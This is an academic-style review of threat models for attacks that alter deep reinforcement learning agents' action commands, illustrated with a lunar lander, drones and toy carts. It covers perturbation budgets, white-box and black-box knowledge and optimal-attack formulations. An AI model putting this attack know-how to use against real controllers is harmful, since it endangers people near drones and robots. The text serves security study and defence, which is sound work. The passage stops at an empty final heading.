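# Attacks on the actions of deep reinforcement learning agents: what the attacker is assumed to have

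## The attack and the three capabilities it assumes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score in some environment. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have trained such agents to stabilise and race drones, to walk four-legged robots over rough ground and to manage energy use. In each case, the agent sends motors or other software a sequence of commands, one per time step, called the action stream.

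An action attack, which many papers call an "action-space attack", changes an agent's commands after the agent has chosen them and before the environment carries them out. For example, the network may command a gentle descent, but the engine receives a command for a steep one. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed work published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most attacks tamper with the agent's observations, surroundings or training data, while relatively few target its actions or rewards.

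How dangerous an action attack is depends heavily on what the attacker is assumed to have. Security researchers state these assumptions in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and limits. The usual reference for action attacks is the threat model in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) still cites that paper when defining the attack for drones.

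### The vocabulary, on a lunar lander

Lee and colleagues report their main results on Lunar Lander, a small simulated task in which an agent lands a spacecraft. At each time step the craft is in a state s, made up of its position, speed and tilt. The agent chooses an action a, which here consists of two numbers, one for the engine that pushes up and down and one for the engines that push left and right. The environment, here the simulator, computes the next state from s and a. It also returns a reward r, a number that rises with a good landing and falls as the craft burns fuel. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the weights of the policy's neural network to increase the total reward.

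Training aims at the whole sum of rewards, and the name for that sum is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a landing bonus of 100 points ten steps away adds about 35 points to the return from the current step.

The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Suppose the lander is low and falling fast. Firing the main engine burns fuel, so the immediate reward is poor, but the Q-value is high because the craft survives. Cutting the engine saves fuel for one step but has a very low Q-value. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws the same distinction between immediate reward and long-run value, and says that an effective agent chooses by value.

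An attacker can use the Q-function to find the most harmful action, which is the one with the lowest Q-value. This assumes that the agent returns to its normal behaviour immediately afterwards, because Q-values are defined under that assumption.

Some agents learn a Q-function and pick the action with the highest value. Others, including those trained with the widely used PPO algorithm, store the policy directly as a set of probabilities over actions. Lee and colleagues attacked both kinds. They didn't have the true reward function, so they used the network's learned Q-values or action probabilities as a surrogate, assuming that an action the agent is likely to choose also yields a high reward.

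### One time step, and four places to interfere

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides a time step into four moments. The environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation of that state, which may be partial or noisy, the environment receives the agent's action, and the agent receives its reward. An attacker between the agent and the environment can falsify what passes at each of these moments.

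| Attack | What the attacker changes | On the lander | What changes as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The environment itself | Shoving the craft sideways | The observation, the reward and the next state |
| Observation | The reading that reaches the agent | Reporting a false altitude | The agent's choice of action |
| Action | The command on its way to the environment | Weakening the engine command | The reward and the next state |
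| Reward | The score that reaches the agent | Scoring a crash as a landing | What the agent learns, if it is still learning |

The last row applies only during training, because a trained agent with fixed weights doesn't use the reward. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) leave reward tampering out of their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, for this reason.

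Observation attacks and action attacks can both make the lander fire the wrong engine, but they do so in different ways. An observation attack works through the network. As Schott and colleagues point out, a false reading alters the future only if it changes the policy's decision. A network that gives the same answer to slightly different readings will therefore be unaffected by many false ones. An action attack changes the command after the network has chosen it, so the network's robustness to odd inputs doesn't help. The altered command acts directly on the physics, and a change at one step affects every later state.

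Their own example is a self-driving car whose policy picks a steering angle α, but whose wheels turn by α + ε. The survey classifies this as a change to the environment's dynamics, along with attacks that move other cars around, because the agent cannot distinguish an altered command from a change in how the environment responds. But an attacker who controls only the actions can make a machine do only what its actuators already allow. On the lander, the attacker can misuse the engines but cannot change gravity or move the ground.

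The attack changes the agent's actions after the policy has computed them and leaves its inputs and weights unchanged. Salehi and Pattabiraman show how this is possible in a drone's software. Their control policy reads position and velocity and produces four commands (pitch, roll, thrust and a gain that scales overall speed). The weights never change after training, so they can be stored in read-only memory, but the commands change at every control step and must stay in writable memory until the actuators read them. An attacker who exploits a memory bug can overwrite the commands before they are read. Checks on the weights, the inputs or the policy's computed output would not detect the change, which shows only in how the drone flies. They say hardware interlocks also help little, because manufacturers design them for gross failures such as the loss of a motor, not for a small, steady bias.

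This threat model is supported by a simulation, which makes the attack plausible but does not show that anyone has carried it out. The attacker does not tamper with the sensors, so at the next time step the policy receives a true reading of where the altered command has put the drone.

### Trained agents, and what the attacker wants

Attackers can also strike earlier. During training they can corrupt the data, the rewards or the actions, and the agent then learns the wrong policy. The damage ends up in the weights and stays there after the attacker has gone. An attack on a trained agent, which Wu and colleagues place in the "inference phase", leaves no such trace. If the attacker stops altering the commands, the policy is the one the engineers built, although the machine may by then be in a state from which no policy can save it. The attacks at issue here are of this later kind. (Developers,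 too, perturb actions during training, in order to harden the agent. That practice is adversarial training, and it counts as a defence.)

Lee and colleagues assume an attacker whose goal is to minimise the agent's discounted return. This attack is untargeted, meaning that the attacker wants the agent to do badly but has no particular outcome in mind. McMahan and colleagues distinguish untargeted from targeted attacks by a score g that the attacker tries to maximise. In the untargeted case, g = −r, where r is the agent's reward. In one common targeted case, g is 1 when the action matches the one that a policy chosen by the attacker would have taken, and 0 otherwise. Schott and colleagues give a different targeted example, in which the attacker scores points for crashing the vehicle.

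An untargeted attack tries to reduce the agent's reward, and the resulting harm may not be the kind a bystander would worry about. In one attacked episode that Lee and colleagues show, the lander touched down, lifted off again and hovered until time ran out. The attacker hadn't specified hovering, but it lowered the reward because the reward function penalizes fuel use.

### The three capabilities

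The first thing Lee and colleagues give their attacker is access to the action stream. If a is the nominal action, the one the agent chose, the attacker adds a perturbation δ and the environment receives a + δ. There is a cap on δ. In its simplest form, for a single command, the cap reads

|δ| ≤ b

at every time step, where b is the per-step budget. With b = 0.1, a command of 0.6 can arrive as anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The authors offer two physical readings of b: the energy it takes to influence an actuator, or the size of change that would go unnoticed. Other kinds of budget exist, among them one that the attacker may spread unevenly over several steps. McMahan and colleagues state the limit more generally, as a set of feasible replacements for each action, which may depend on the current state and on what the agent has just observed.

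Research on these attacks needs some cap of this sort, because an attacker who can write any command controls the machine directly and the trained network becomes irrelevant. The interesting question is how much an attacker can achieve with small changes to the agent's commands.

The attacker is also assumed to have access to the training environment, in practice a copy of the simulator. The attacker runs the agent ahead on the copy to see where the craft would be several steps later, and works out a whole sequence of perturbations before applying the first to the real system. Only an attack that plans ahead needs this access. Lee and colleagues also built a myopic attack, which chooses each perturbation for the present step alone, and its algorithm does not use a simulator.

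The remaining capability is knowledge of the trained network's architecture and weights. This lets the attacker predict what the agent would do if left alone, and compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the action most reduces the estimated return. An attack with this much knowledge is called a white-box attack. The assumption comes from earlier work on adversarial machine learning.

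Both attacks in the paper also require the current state, which is missing from the list. A Q-value depends on both a state and an action, so the attacker can't compute its gradient without knowing the lander's state. The planning attack depends on the state even more directly, because the simulated copy must be in exactly the same state as the real system. Lee and colleagues did this by starting both environments from the same random seed and replaying the entire history of actions on the copy at every step. They concede that this may be slow, and suggest instead giving the attacker direct access to the state, through changes to the software platform or, in real-life problems, through observation.

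Replay works in a simulator because the same seed and the same actions always produce the same flight. On a physical machine, disturbances such as gusts of wind can't be reproduced from a seed, so the attacker would have to read the sensors or watch the machine closely from outside. That may well require a separate break-in from the one that gave access to the action stream.

Salehi and Pattabiraman assume much less in their drone study. Their attacker can overwrite the commands with a bias of chosen size, pattern and duration, but the threat model doesn't include a copy of the simulator or gradients. Write access to the commands is therefore enough for some kind of action attack, and the simulator and the weights make the attack better. Experiments are needed to measure how much better, though a very small example already gives some idea.

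### A closed-loop victim with no active defence

Lee and colleagues make two assumptions about the victim as well. It is a closed-loop system, and it has no active defence.

In a closed loop, the agent observes the result of each action before it chooses the next one. For example, a cart on a line should stay at position x = 0. Each step changes its position by a + δ, where a is the agent's action and δ is what the attacker adds. The policy is a = −0.5x, which corrects half the error at each step. The cart starts at 0 and the attacker adds δ = 0.1 at every step. After one step the cart is at 0.1. The policy then commands −0.05, so the cart moves to 0.15. It continues to 0.175 and 0.1875 and settles at 0.2, where the policy commands −0.1 and cancels the attacker's push.

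In an open loop, where an engineer has fixed all the commands at zero in advance, nothing corrects the cart's movement, so the same attack moves it 0.1 further every step. After 50 steps the cart is at 5.0, twenty-five times as far out as in the closed loop.

The first cart resists the attack through its ordinary control, with no added defence, and this works because the position reading is still true. The policy responds to the cart being off its mark, as it would if the floor sloped, but it cannot detect that a command was altered. The correction is incomplete, and the cart stays 0.2 away from where it should be for as long as the attack lasts.

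Knowing the policy would not help the attacker with this cart. Each step halves the error and then adds at most b, so with b = 0.1 no sequence of perturbations can push the cart beyond 0.2. To hold it at 5.0, the attacker would need a push of 2.5 at every step.

If the policy is instead a = −1.8x, the controller overcorrects. Without an attack, it still brings the cart back to 0, but the cart swings from side to side on the way. A constant push of 0.1 now moves the cart less than before, to about 0.056. But an attacker who knows the policy can predict each swing and push in the same direction. Each step then keeps 0.8 of the existing error and adds 0.1 to it, so the swings grow towards 0.5 on either side. That is nine times the displacement from the constant push, with the same per-step budget, and all of the gain comes from knowing the policy.

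Feedback also fails when the agent is too weak to cancel the attacker's push. If the first cart's motor can deliver at most 0.05 per step in either direction, the attacker's 0.1 exceeds that limit by 0.05, and after 50 steps the cart is at 2.55 and still moving.

Feedback seems to give trained controllers on more complicated machines some protection, but not enough. Salehi and Pattabiraman flew a simulated quadcopter under an ordinary reinforcement learning controller while biasing one command at a time, for up to 90 to 150 seconds depending on the command. The controller completed 64% of its missions with the gain command under attack and 61% with thrust, but only 19% with roll and 18% with pitch. When they biased all four commands together, using a smaller range for most of them, it completed no missions and crashed every time. They report no completion rate for the controller without an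 attack, so it is uncertain how many of the failures the attack caused. However, in attack-free training the controller reached the same reward as the protected version, which suggests that it could fly well.

Lee and colleagues do not include an active defence, meaning a mechanism that detects, blocks or corrects altered commands while the agent runs. This gives later work an undefended baseline against which to measure defences. The victim still has its feedback, however, so a successful attack has to overcome the resistance that feedback provides.

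## White-box attacks in adversarial machine learning, and what carries over

The white-box assumption comes from research on image classifiers, networks that label pictures, for example as "cat" or "7". An attacker can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network mislabels it. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

### Two gradient attacks on a classifier

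A classifier's loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the network with weights θ is about a picture x whose correct label is y. Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker who has a copy of the network can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the picture, which shows whether lightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the fast gradient sign method on this calculation:

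x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same amount, ε. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, moving every pixel by 0.25 made a simple classifier get 99.9% of the digits wrong and a stronger network 89.4%, although a person can still read digits altered this much.

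They explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose the network computes a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have an average size of m. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by εmn, so the effect increases with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes only slightly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and if the weights are of similar size, it typically shifts the sum by only about εm√n. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so following the gradient shifts such a sum about 28 times as far as noise does.

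The fast gradient sign method takes one large step and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way. In a real network the slope changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

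Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. If the limit is 0.03, a pixel that starts at 0.50 may end anywhere between 0.47 and 0.53. Three upward steps of 0.01 take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53.

Mądry and colleagues ran this attack on five pictures from each of two datasets, starting from 100,000 random points per picture, and the final losses were close together. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, but concede that isolated points with higher loss may exist. They also trained networks to resist the attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their best network classified 46% of the pictures correctly under a white-box attack and 64% when the attacker had no access to the network.

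### From pictures to policies

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to agents that play four Atari games from screen pixels. They perturbed the images the agents receive, so this is an observation attack.

The method needs a correct label, which a game doesn't provide. Huang and colleagues used the agent's own preferred action as the label, assuming that a trained agent plays well. Lee and colleagues made much the same assumption when they used the agent's action probabilities in place of the true reward.

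With ε = 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack in many cases cut the agent's score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the picture is stored in the usual 8 bits per pixel, where brightness moves in steps of about 0.004. Huang and colleagues conclude from this that nobody could tell the original and altered pictures apart. For the same reason, an attacker couldn't deliver this perturbation through an 8-bit camera or image file, and would have to write directly to the network's input.

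Huang and colleagues then denied the attacker access to the target network. The attacker had to train a separate agent on the same game, compute the perturbations on that agent and apply them to the original one. The attack weakened as the attacker knew less, but it still did serious damage in most games. They call this a black-box attack, although the attacker still has the training environment, one of the three capabilities on Lee and colleagues' list.

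*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), provides a common set of definitions for these levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, and may at most submit inputs and see the predictions. A gray-box attacker is in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights, or have data like those used in training. By these definitions, the "black-box" attackers in the Atari experiments are gray-box, because even the least informed of them can collect data from the same game.

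Action attacks fit the NIST taxonomy less well, because its list of attacker capabilities doesn't include changing a model's output after the model has computed it. The list has six capabilities: control of the training data, of their labels, of the model, of the inputs at test time or of the source code, and permission to query the model. NIST also leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to conventional cybersecurity. An action attack belongs partly to both fields, since the attacker needs a conventional break-in to reach the commands and may then use adversarial machine learning to choose the perturbation.

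### Why grant the attacker full knowledge

Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, is that a cryptographic system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply it to machine learning and say that anyone who proposes a defence should assume the attacker knows all about it. They allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody should be able to work it out by using the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, as does random noise that a defence draws afresh for every input.

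A policy's weights are much less suitable as a secret, because replacing them means training a new agent and they can leak through ordinary use. NIST's taxonomy includes attacks that extract information about a model by querying it.

The history of published defences supports the principle. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker, for instance by passing each picture through a clean-up step that has no usable gradient. Because such a step returns nearly the same picture that it receives, the attacker can run it as normal but compute the gradient as if it changed nothing. An attacker who didn't know about the step would have had no reason to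 try this. Using this method and related ones, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence had set for the attacker.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later circumvented thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The developers of these defences had tried to test them against attackers who adapt, but not hard enough. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

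This record is a strong reason to test defences against well-informed attackers. It is a weaker reason to give Lee and colleagues' attacker full knowledge, because their victim has no active defence for the attacker to adapt to. A different argument for using a well-informed attacker does apply to undefended agents. Carlini and colleagues point out that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion trials from one that never fails, since even a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. A deliberate search for the worst case may find it. If a well-informed attacker searches hard and finds no failure, engineers have good evidence that chance disturbances won't break the system either. On this view the attacker is a testing tool, so it need not resemble any real person.

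However, this evidence depends on how well the attack searches, because a gradient attack can get stuck and make a fragile system look robust. Athalye and colleagues suggest comparing the white-box attack with a black-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack does more damage, something is wrong with the white-box attack.

### The objection that nobody faces this attacker

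In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that most papers on defences study "toy games" that correspond to no specific security problem. They mainly criticise the rule that the attacker may make only small changes. For example, a pirate streaming a boxing match may want to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers don't mind a cropped picture, so the changes need not be invisible. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who claim a security motive to describe at least one realistic attacker who would have to follow the rules they set.

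The same test raises a problem for action attacks. Someone who can overwrite a drone's commands, read its weights and follow its exact state could simply switch off the motors. Explaining why this attacker would settle for small perturbations requires a further assumption, such as that the attacker wants the crash to look like an accident, or that the hardware limits how far the commands can be changed.

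Some evidence from real attacks also suggests that attackers use simple methods. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradient-based optimisation. But the sample included only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded an optimised attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

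Carlini and colleagues agree that limiting attackers to small changes is artificial, but say that a system which fails under this limit will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Their reasoning is sound when the real attacker has more freedom than the imagined one. But an intruder who attacks an agent's actions may be able to make much larger changes than the per-step budget allows while knowing much less about the agent. An agent's performance under small, perfectly informed perturbations therefore doesn't establish whether a real intruder would succeed.

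Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) make the objection specifically about agents in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, saying that attackers in practice rarely have free access to the training environment or to the policy's inputs and outputs. Their own attacker is another player in the same game, such as an opponent in simulated sumo wrestling. It disturbs the victim only through its own moves and knows neither the victim's weights nor the environment's dynamics. But it sees the victim's observations and learns by playing against the victim many times. The method also replaces some of the victim's actions with random ones to find the moments when a mistake does the most harm. All this requires an environment in which the attacker can run the victim at will, so even an attack meant to work without the training environment is hard to carry out without it.

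### What "white-box" covers in reinforcement learning

An attacker who has an image classifier's network and the input picture can compute everything that gradient attacks require. Because a reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment, the knowledge that helps an attacker is spread over several items, which may be in different places.

| Item | Where it usually is | What it lets an action attacker do |
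|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | On the machine | Predict the agent's command in any given state, and so how it will correct a disturbance |
| Value function | On the machine if the agent chooses by Q-values; otherwise often only with the developer | Rank the possible commands in a state by long-run harm, without simulating what follows |
| Environment dynamics | In the developer's simulator, and roughly in the physics of any similar machine | Predict where an altered command will take the machine and, with the weights, plan several steps ahead |
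| Reward function | In the developer's training code | Score a planned attack by the agent's own measure of success |
| Current state | In the sensor readings, and partly visible from outside | Apply the other items to the present moment, and choose when to strike |

An attacker can have some of these without the others. An intruder who exploits a memory bug to overwrite a drone's commands may also be able to read its memory, which could reveal the weights and the current state. Storing the weights in read-only memory, as Salehi and Pattabiraman describe, prevents an intruder from changing them but not from copying them. The simulator and the reward function, however, would still be on the developer's computers.

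The policy's weights also don't always include a usable value function. Agents trained by A3C, one of the methods in the Atari experiments, learn a policy and a separate function V(s), which estimates how good a state is. The agent needs V(s) only during training, so the developer may leave it out of the finished product. Even an attacker who obtained V(s) could not rank commands with it directly, because V(s), unlike Q(s, a), doesn't take an action as input. The attacker would also have to know the dynamics to work out which state each command leads to.

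An attacker can more easily do without the reward function, as Lee and colleagues' surrogate shows. An attacker who only wants the drone to crash doesn't need it, because a crash is easy to recognise.

Some recent papers list everything the attacker is assumed to have. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has the victim's policy, all its defences, a clean copy of the environment and the true state in real time. Such a list is more informative than the label "white-box" because a reader can ask whether a real attacker could get each item and how much worse the attack would be without it.

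The overcorrecting cart from the previous section shows that an attacker may need to know very little. The attacker can drive the cart's swings towards 0.5 without knowing where the cart is. Alternating pushes, 0.1 to the right and then 0.1 to the left, lead to the same result from any starting position, because the effect of the starting position gradually fades. The attacker doesn't need the exact policy either, only the knowledge that the cart overshoots at every step, which anyone could see by watching it for a few seconds. A trained network controlling a drone is far more complicated, and experiments are needed to find out how much knowledge an attack on one requires.

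### Where the comparison with images fails

Most defences against altered observations work on the network's input. Sun and colleagues describe some that smooth the policy, so that similar observations lead to similar actions, and others that use a diffusion model, a kind of network that removes noise, to reconstruct the true observation. An action attack leaves the observation unaltered, so a diffusion model has nothing to correct. Smoothing can't block the altered command because it acts before the attacker changes it.

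Smoothing does affect how the agent reacts afterwards, which can help or hurt. Suppose an engineer smooths the two carts' policies by halving their response to any error. The gentler cart's policy goes from a = −0.5x to a = −0.25x, and the furthest that pushes of 0.1 can move it doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The overcorrecting cart's policy goes from a = −1.8x to a = −0.9x, and its worst displacement falls from 0.5 to about 0.11. A developer who has hardened an agent against false observations therefore can't assume that it has become safer or less safe against altered commands. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* similarly notes that adversarial training does not transfer from one threat model to another.

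The limit on perturbation size also means something different for attacks on agents. Mądry and colleagues chose their limit to capture whether two pictures look alike to a person, though it is a rough measure even for pictures. Sun and colleagues attacked a simulated driving agent using projected gradient descent with a limit of 15/255 per pixel. The noise was easy to see, but the pedestrians in the picture stayed where they were. Their own attack ignores the pixel limit and uses a diffusion model to remove the pedestrians, leaving a natural-looking picture.

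People don't inspect a stream of actions as they would an image. A drone's motors, for example, receive new commands many times a second, and no person reads them. A program that compares each command the policy sent with the one the motor received can detect a change of 0.001 as easily as a change of 0.5, provided that the attacker hasn't tampered with the program too. Without such a program, the machine's motion may still reveal the attack, but that motion depends on more than the size of each perturbation. The same constant push moves a cart without feedback much further than one with gentle feedback. Whether anyone notices depends on what the defender measures and how much the machine's motion normally varies, and control theorists have expressed this as formal conditions. A small perturbation bound b therefore isn't enough to show that an attack is hidden, though it may still mean that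 the attacker is weak.

An altered command also changes the state from which the agent must continue, whereas a mistake about one image has no effect on the next. This partly makes up for how few numbers an action attack can change. By Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, using the gradient to change n numbers has an advantage of about √n over random noise, which is only 1.4 for the lander's two engine commands. Over 100 time steps, the attacker chooses 200 numbers, so the advantage would be about 14 if every change still mattered equally at the end. In practice, the agent's corrections reduce the effect of early changes, so the true figure could be much lower.

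The attacker's errors also accumulate. An attack that plans ahead relies on a forecast of the machine's movement, and Lee and colleagues recompute their plan at every step because the simulated and actual paths drift apart. For a cart without feedback, a forecast error of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.5 after 50 steps. For the gentler cart, the same error never adds up to more than 0.02, because the policy keeps pulling the cart back towards its mark. This feedback limits the damage from an attack, but it can also make the victim easier to predict.

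## Theory: budgets and the optimal attack

Lee and colleagues' per-step budget is the simplest limit on an action attack, but theorists use several other kinds of budget, which permit very different attacks. For example, an attacker who can alter only one step in ten, but by any amount, can turn full thrust into none at that step, which an attacker limited to changing each command by 0.1 cannot do.

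### Five kinds of budget

Most machines take several commands at once, so a per-step budget needs a rule for combining the changes. Lee and colleagues use a norm, which is a measure of the overall size of a list of numbers:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ b

If b = 0.1 and the attacker changes the lander's two engine commands equally, the limit on each change depends on p. With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, so each command can move by 0.05. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance, so each can move by about 0.07. With p = ∞, it is the size of the largest change, so each can move by the full 0.1. On a robot with 16 joints, the corresponding limits would be about 0.006, 0.025 and 0.1 per joint. A reported value of b is therefore hard to interpret without the norm and the number of commands.

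A window budget, B, limits the total perturbation over several steps, and the attacker may divide it unevenly among them. A third kind of budget, used in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021), counts the steps at which the environment receives a different action from the one the agent chose, regardless of the size of the change. Replacing a command of 0.6 with 0.59 therefore uses as much of the budget as replacing it with −1.

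The other two budgets come from work on making agents robust to accidents as well as attacks. They are variants of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, add an adversary that picks an action ā of its own, and they give it influence over the agent's action a in two ways:

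- In the Probabilistic Action Robust MDP (PR-MDP), the environment receives ā with probability α and a the rest of the time.
- In the Noisy Action Robust MDP (NR-MDP), the environment always receives the weighted mix (1 − α)a + αā.

Suppose that actions lie between −1 and 1, and that the adversary's weight in the mix is 0.1. If the agent commands 0, the environment receives 0.1ā, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the largest shift is 0.1. If the agent commands 1, the environment receives 0.9 + 0.1ā, which lies between 0.8 and 1, so the largest shift is 0.2. In general, for a weight α and a command a, the largest shift is α(1 + |a|). The adversary therefore has the most influence when the agent commands −1 or 1, which is also when the agent is least able to compensate, because it has no stronger command available. A mix also never leaves the permitted range, whereas adding 0.1 to a command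 of 1 gives 1.1, which the machine would have to cut back to 1.

The table compares the five budgets over 100 steps, with settings that allow the same total shift when the agent always commands 0.

| Budget | Largest total shift if the agent always commands 0 | Largest total shift if the agent always commands 1 | What determines the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step budget, b = 0.1 | 10, at 0.1 per step | 10, at 0.1 per step | The limit applies afresh at every step |
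| Window budget, B = 10 | 10, in as few as 10 steps | 10, in as few as 5 steps | The attacker's choice |
| Count of 10 altered steps | 10, in 10 steps | 20, in 10 steps | The attacker's choice |
| PR-MDP, α = 0.1 | 10 on average, in about 10 steps | 20 on average, in about 10 steps | Chance |
| NR-MDP, α = 0.1 | 10, at 0.1 per step | 20, at 0.2 per step | The limit applies afresh at every step |

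The two budgets of Tessler and colleagues produce the same average command, but the disturbance is rare and strong in the PR-MDP and steady in the NR-MDP. They compare the PR-MDP to someone suddenly pushing a robot, and the NR-MDP to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected. The PR-MDP is an odd model of an intruder because the adversary can prepare the worst action for every state but can't decide when to use it. If a drone is vulnerable only at one particular step of its landing, an adversary with α = 0.1 gets its chance in one landing out of ten, whereas an intruder who can write to the command stream would wait for that step.

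### When randomness protects the agent

Tessler and colleagues prove that every PR-MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, one that always chooses the same action in a given state. In an NR-MDP, the optimal policy may have to choose actions at random.

The PR-MDP is simpler because the environment receives either the agent's action or the adversary's, never a blend of the two. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, write the value of a state as

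V(s) = (1 − α) · maxₐ Q(s, a) + α · minₐ Q(s, a)

where Q already allows for interference at later steps. If the best action in a state has a Q-value of 10 and the worst has −50, then with α = 0.1 the state is worth 9 − 5 = 4. The agent can't improve the second term by choosing differently in this state. It can only avoid reaching states where one bad command is disastrous. Liu and colleagues also show that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, learning the robust policy to high precision takes about as many episodes as the known minimum for ordinary reinforcement learning.

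In an NR-MDP, the agent's and adversary's actions interact. Suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle, steering commands range from −1 to 1, and the agent's reward is the size of the turn, left or right. The adversary has a weight of 0.5, so the car executes the average of the two commands. If the agent always steers 1, the adversary can steer −1, which makes the average 0, and the car hits the obstacle. The adversary can cancel any other fixed command in the same way. But if the agent picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, the expected size of the turn is 0.5 whatever the adversary does.

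The coin helps only because the NR-MDP's adversary chooses from the state alone, without seeing how the coin landed. An attacker with access to the action stream reads the agent's command before altering it, and would cancel the turn every time. McMahan and colleagues, whose attacker sees the command, conclude that the agent gains nothing by randomising. The NR-MDP's adversary is therefore weaker than an intruder who reads commands before rewriting them, even when both have the same weight in the mix.

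### The best attack on a fixed policy

A trained policy stays fixed during the attack, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. McMahan and colleagues therefore formulate the search for the best attack as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which they call a meta-MDP, with the attacker as the agent.

For action attacks, the construction works as follows. The machine is in state s and the policy has just chosen command a. The pair (s, a) is the attacker's state. The attacker's action is a replacement command a†, taken from the set of permitted replacements, written 𝓑(s, a). Under a per-step budget, for example, this set contains every command within b of a. The environment carries out a† and moves to a new state s′, the policy responds with a new command a′, and the attacker faces the pair (s′, a′). If W(s, a) is the most that the attacker can still gain from this point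 on, then

W(s, a) = max E[ g + γ W(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the permitted replacements, E is the average over chance events, and g is the attacker's score for the step (−r in an untargeted attack).

Attacks based on the Q-function have a weakness: they are calculated as if the agent returned to its normal behaviour after one altered command. W corrects this by also accounting for every later attack. A small change that does no harm by itself, but keeps the machine where the attacker can interfere again, has a high W even if it barely affects the Q-value.

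The attacker's problem is an MDP, so by known results it has an optimal attack that uses no randomness and no memory of earlier steps. The attacker can compute this attack in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With 100 states and 5 commands, the attacker has only 500 state-command pairs to consider.

Most machines have so many states that this result is less alarming than it sounds. Six numbers describe the lander's position, speed, tilt and rate of turn, and rounding each to 20 levels gives 64 million states. McMahan and colleagues extend the result to some problems with infinitely many states, but only if both the environment and the policy have a particular linear form, which a deep network generally lacks. Against a deep network, an attacker can still set up the meta-MDP and train their own network to solve it, but the attack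 they find is not guaranteed to be the best.

The construction also shows that trial and error can replace knowledge of the environment and the policy. An attacker with that knowledge can plan the attack in advance, but one without it can learn the attack using any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the number of trials needed is again polynomial. So the attacker doesn't strictly need the network's weights. But each trial requires a victim that follows the same policy, and the attacker has to see the state, the command and the reward at every step. A simulator and a working copy of the agent let the attacker run thousands of trials unnoticed, without the risk of crashing a real drone on the first one.

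### Saving the budget for the right moment

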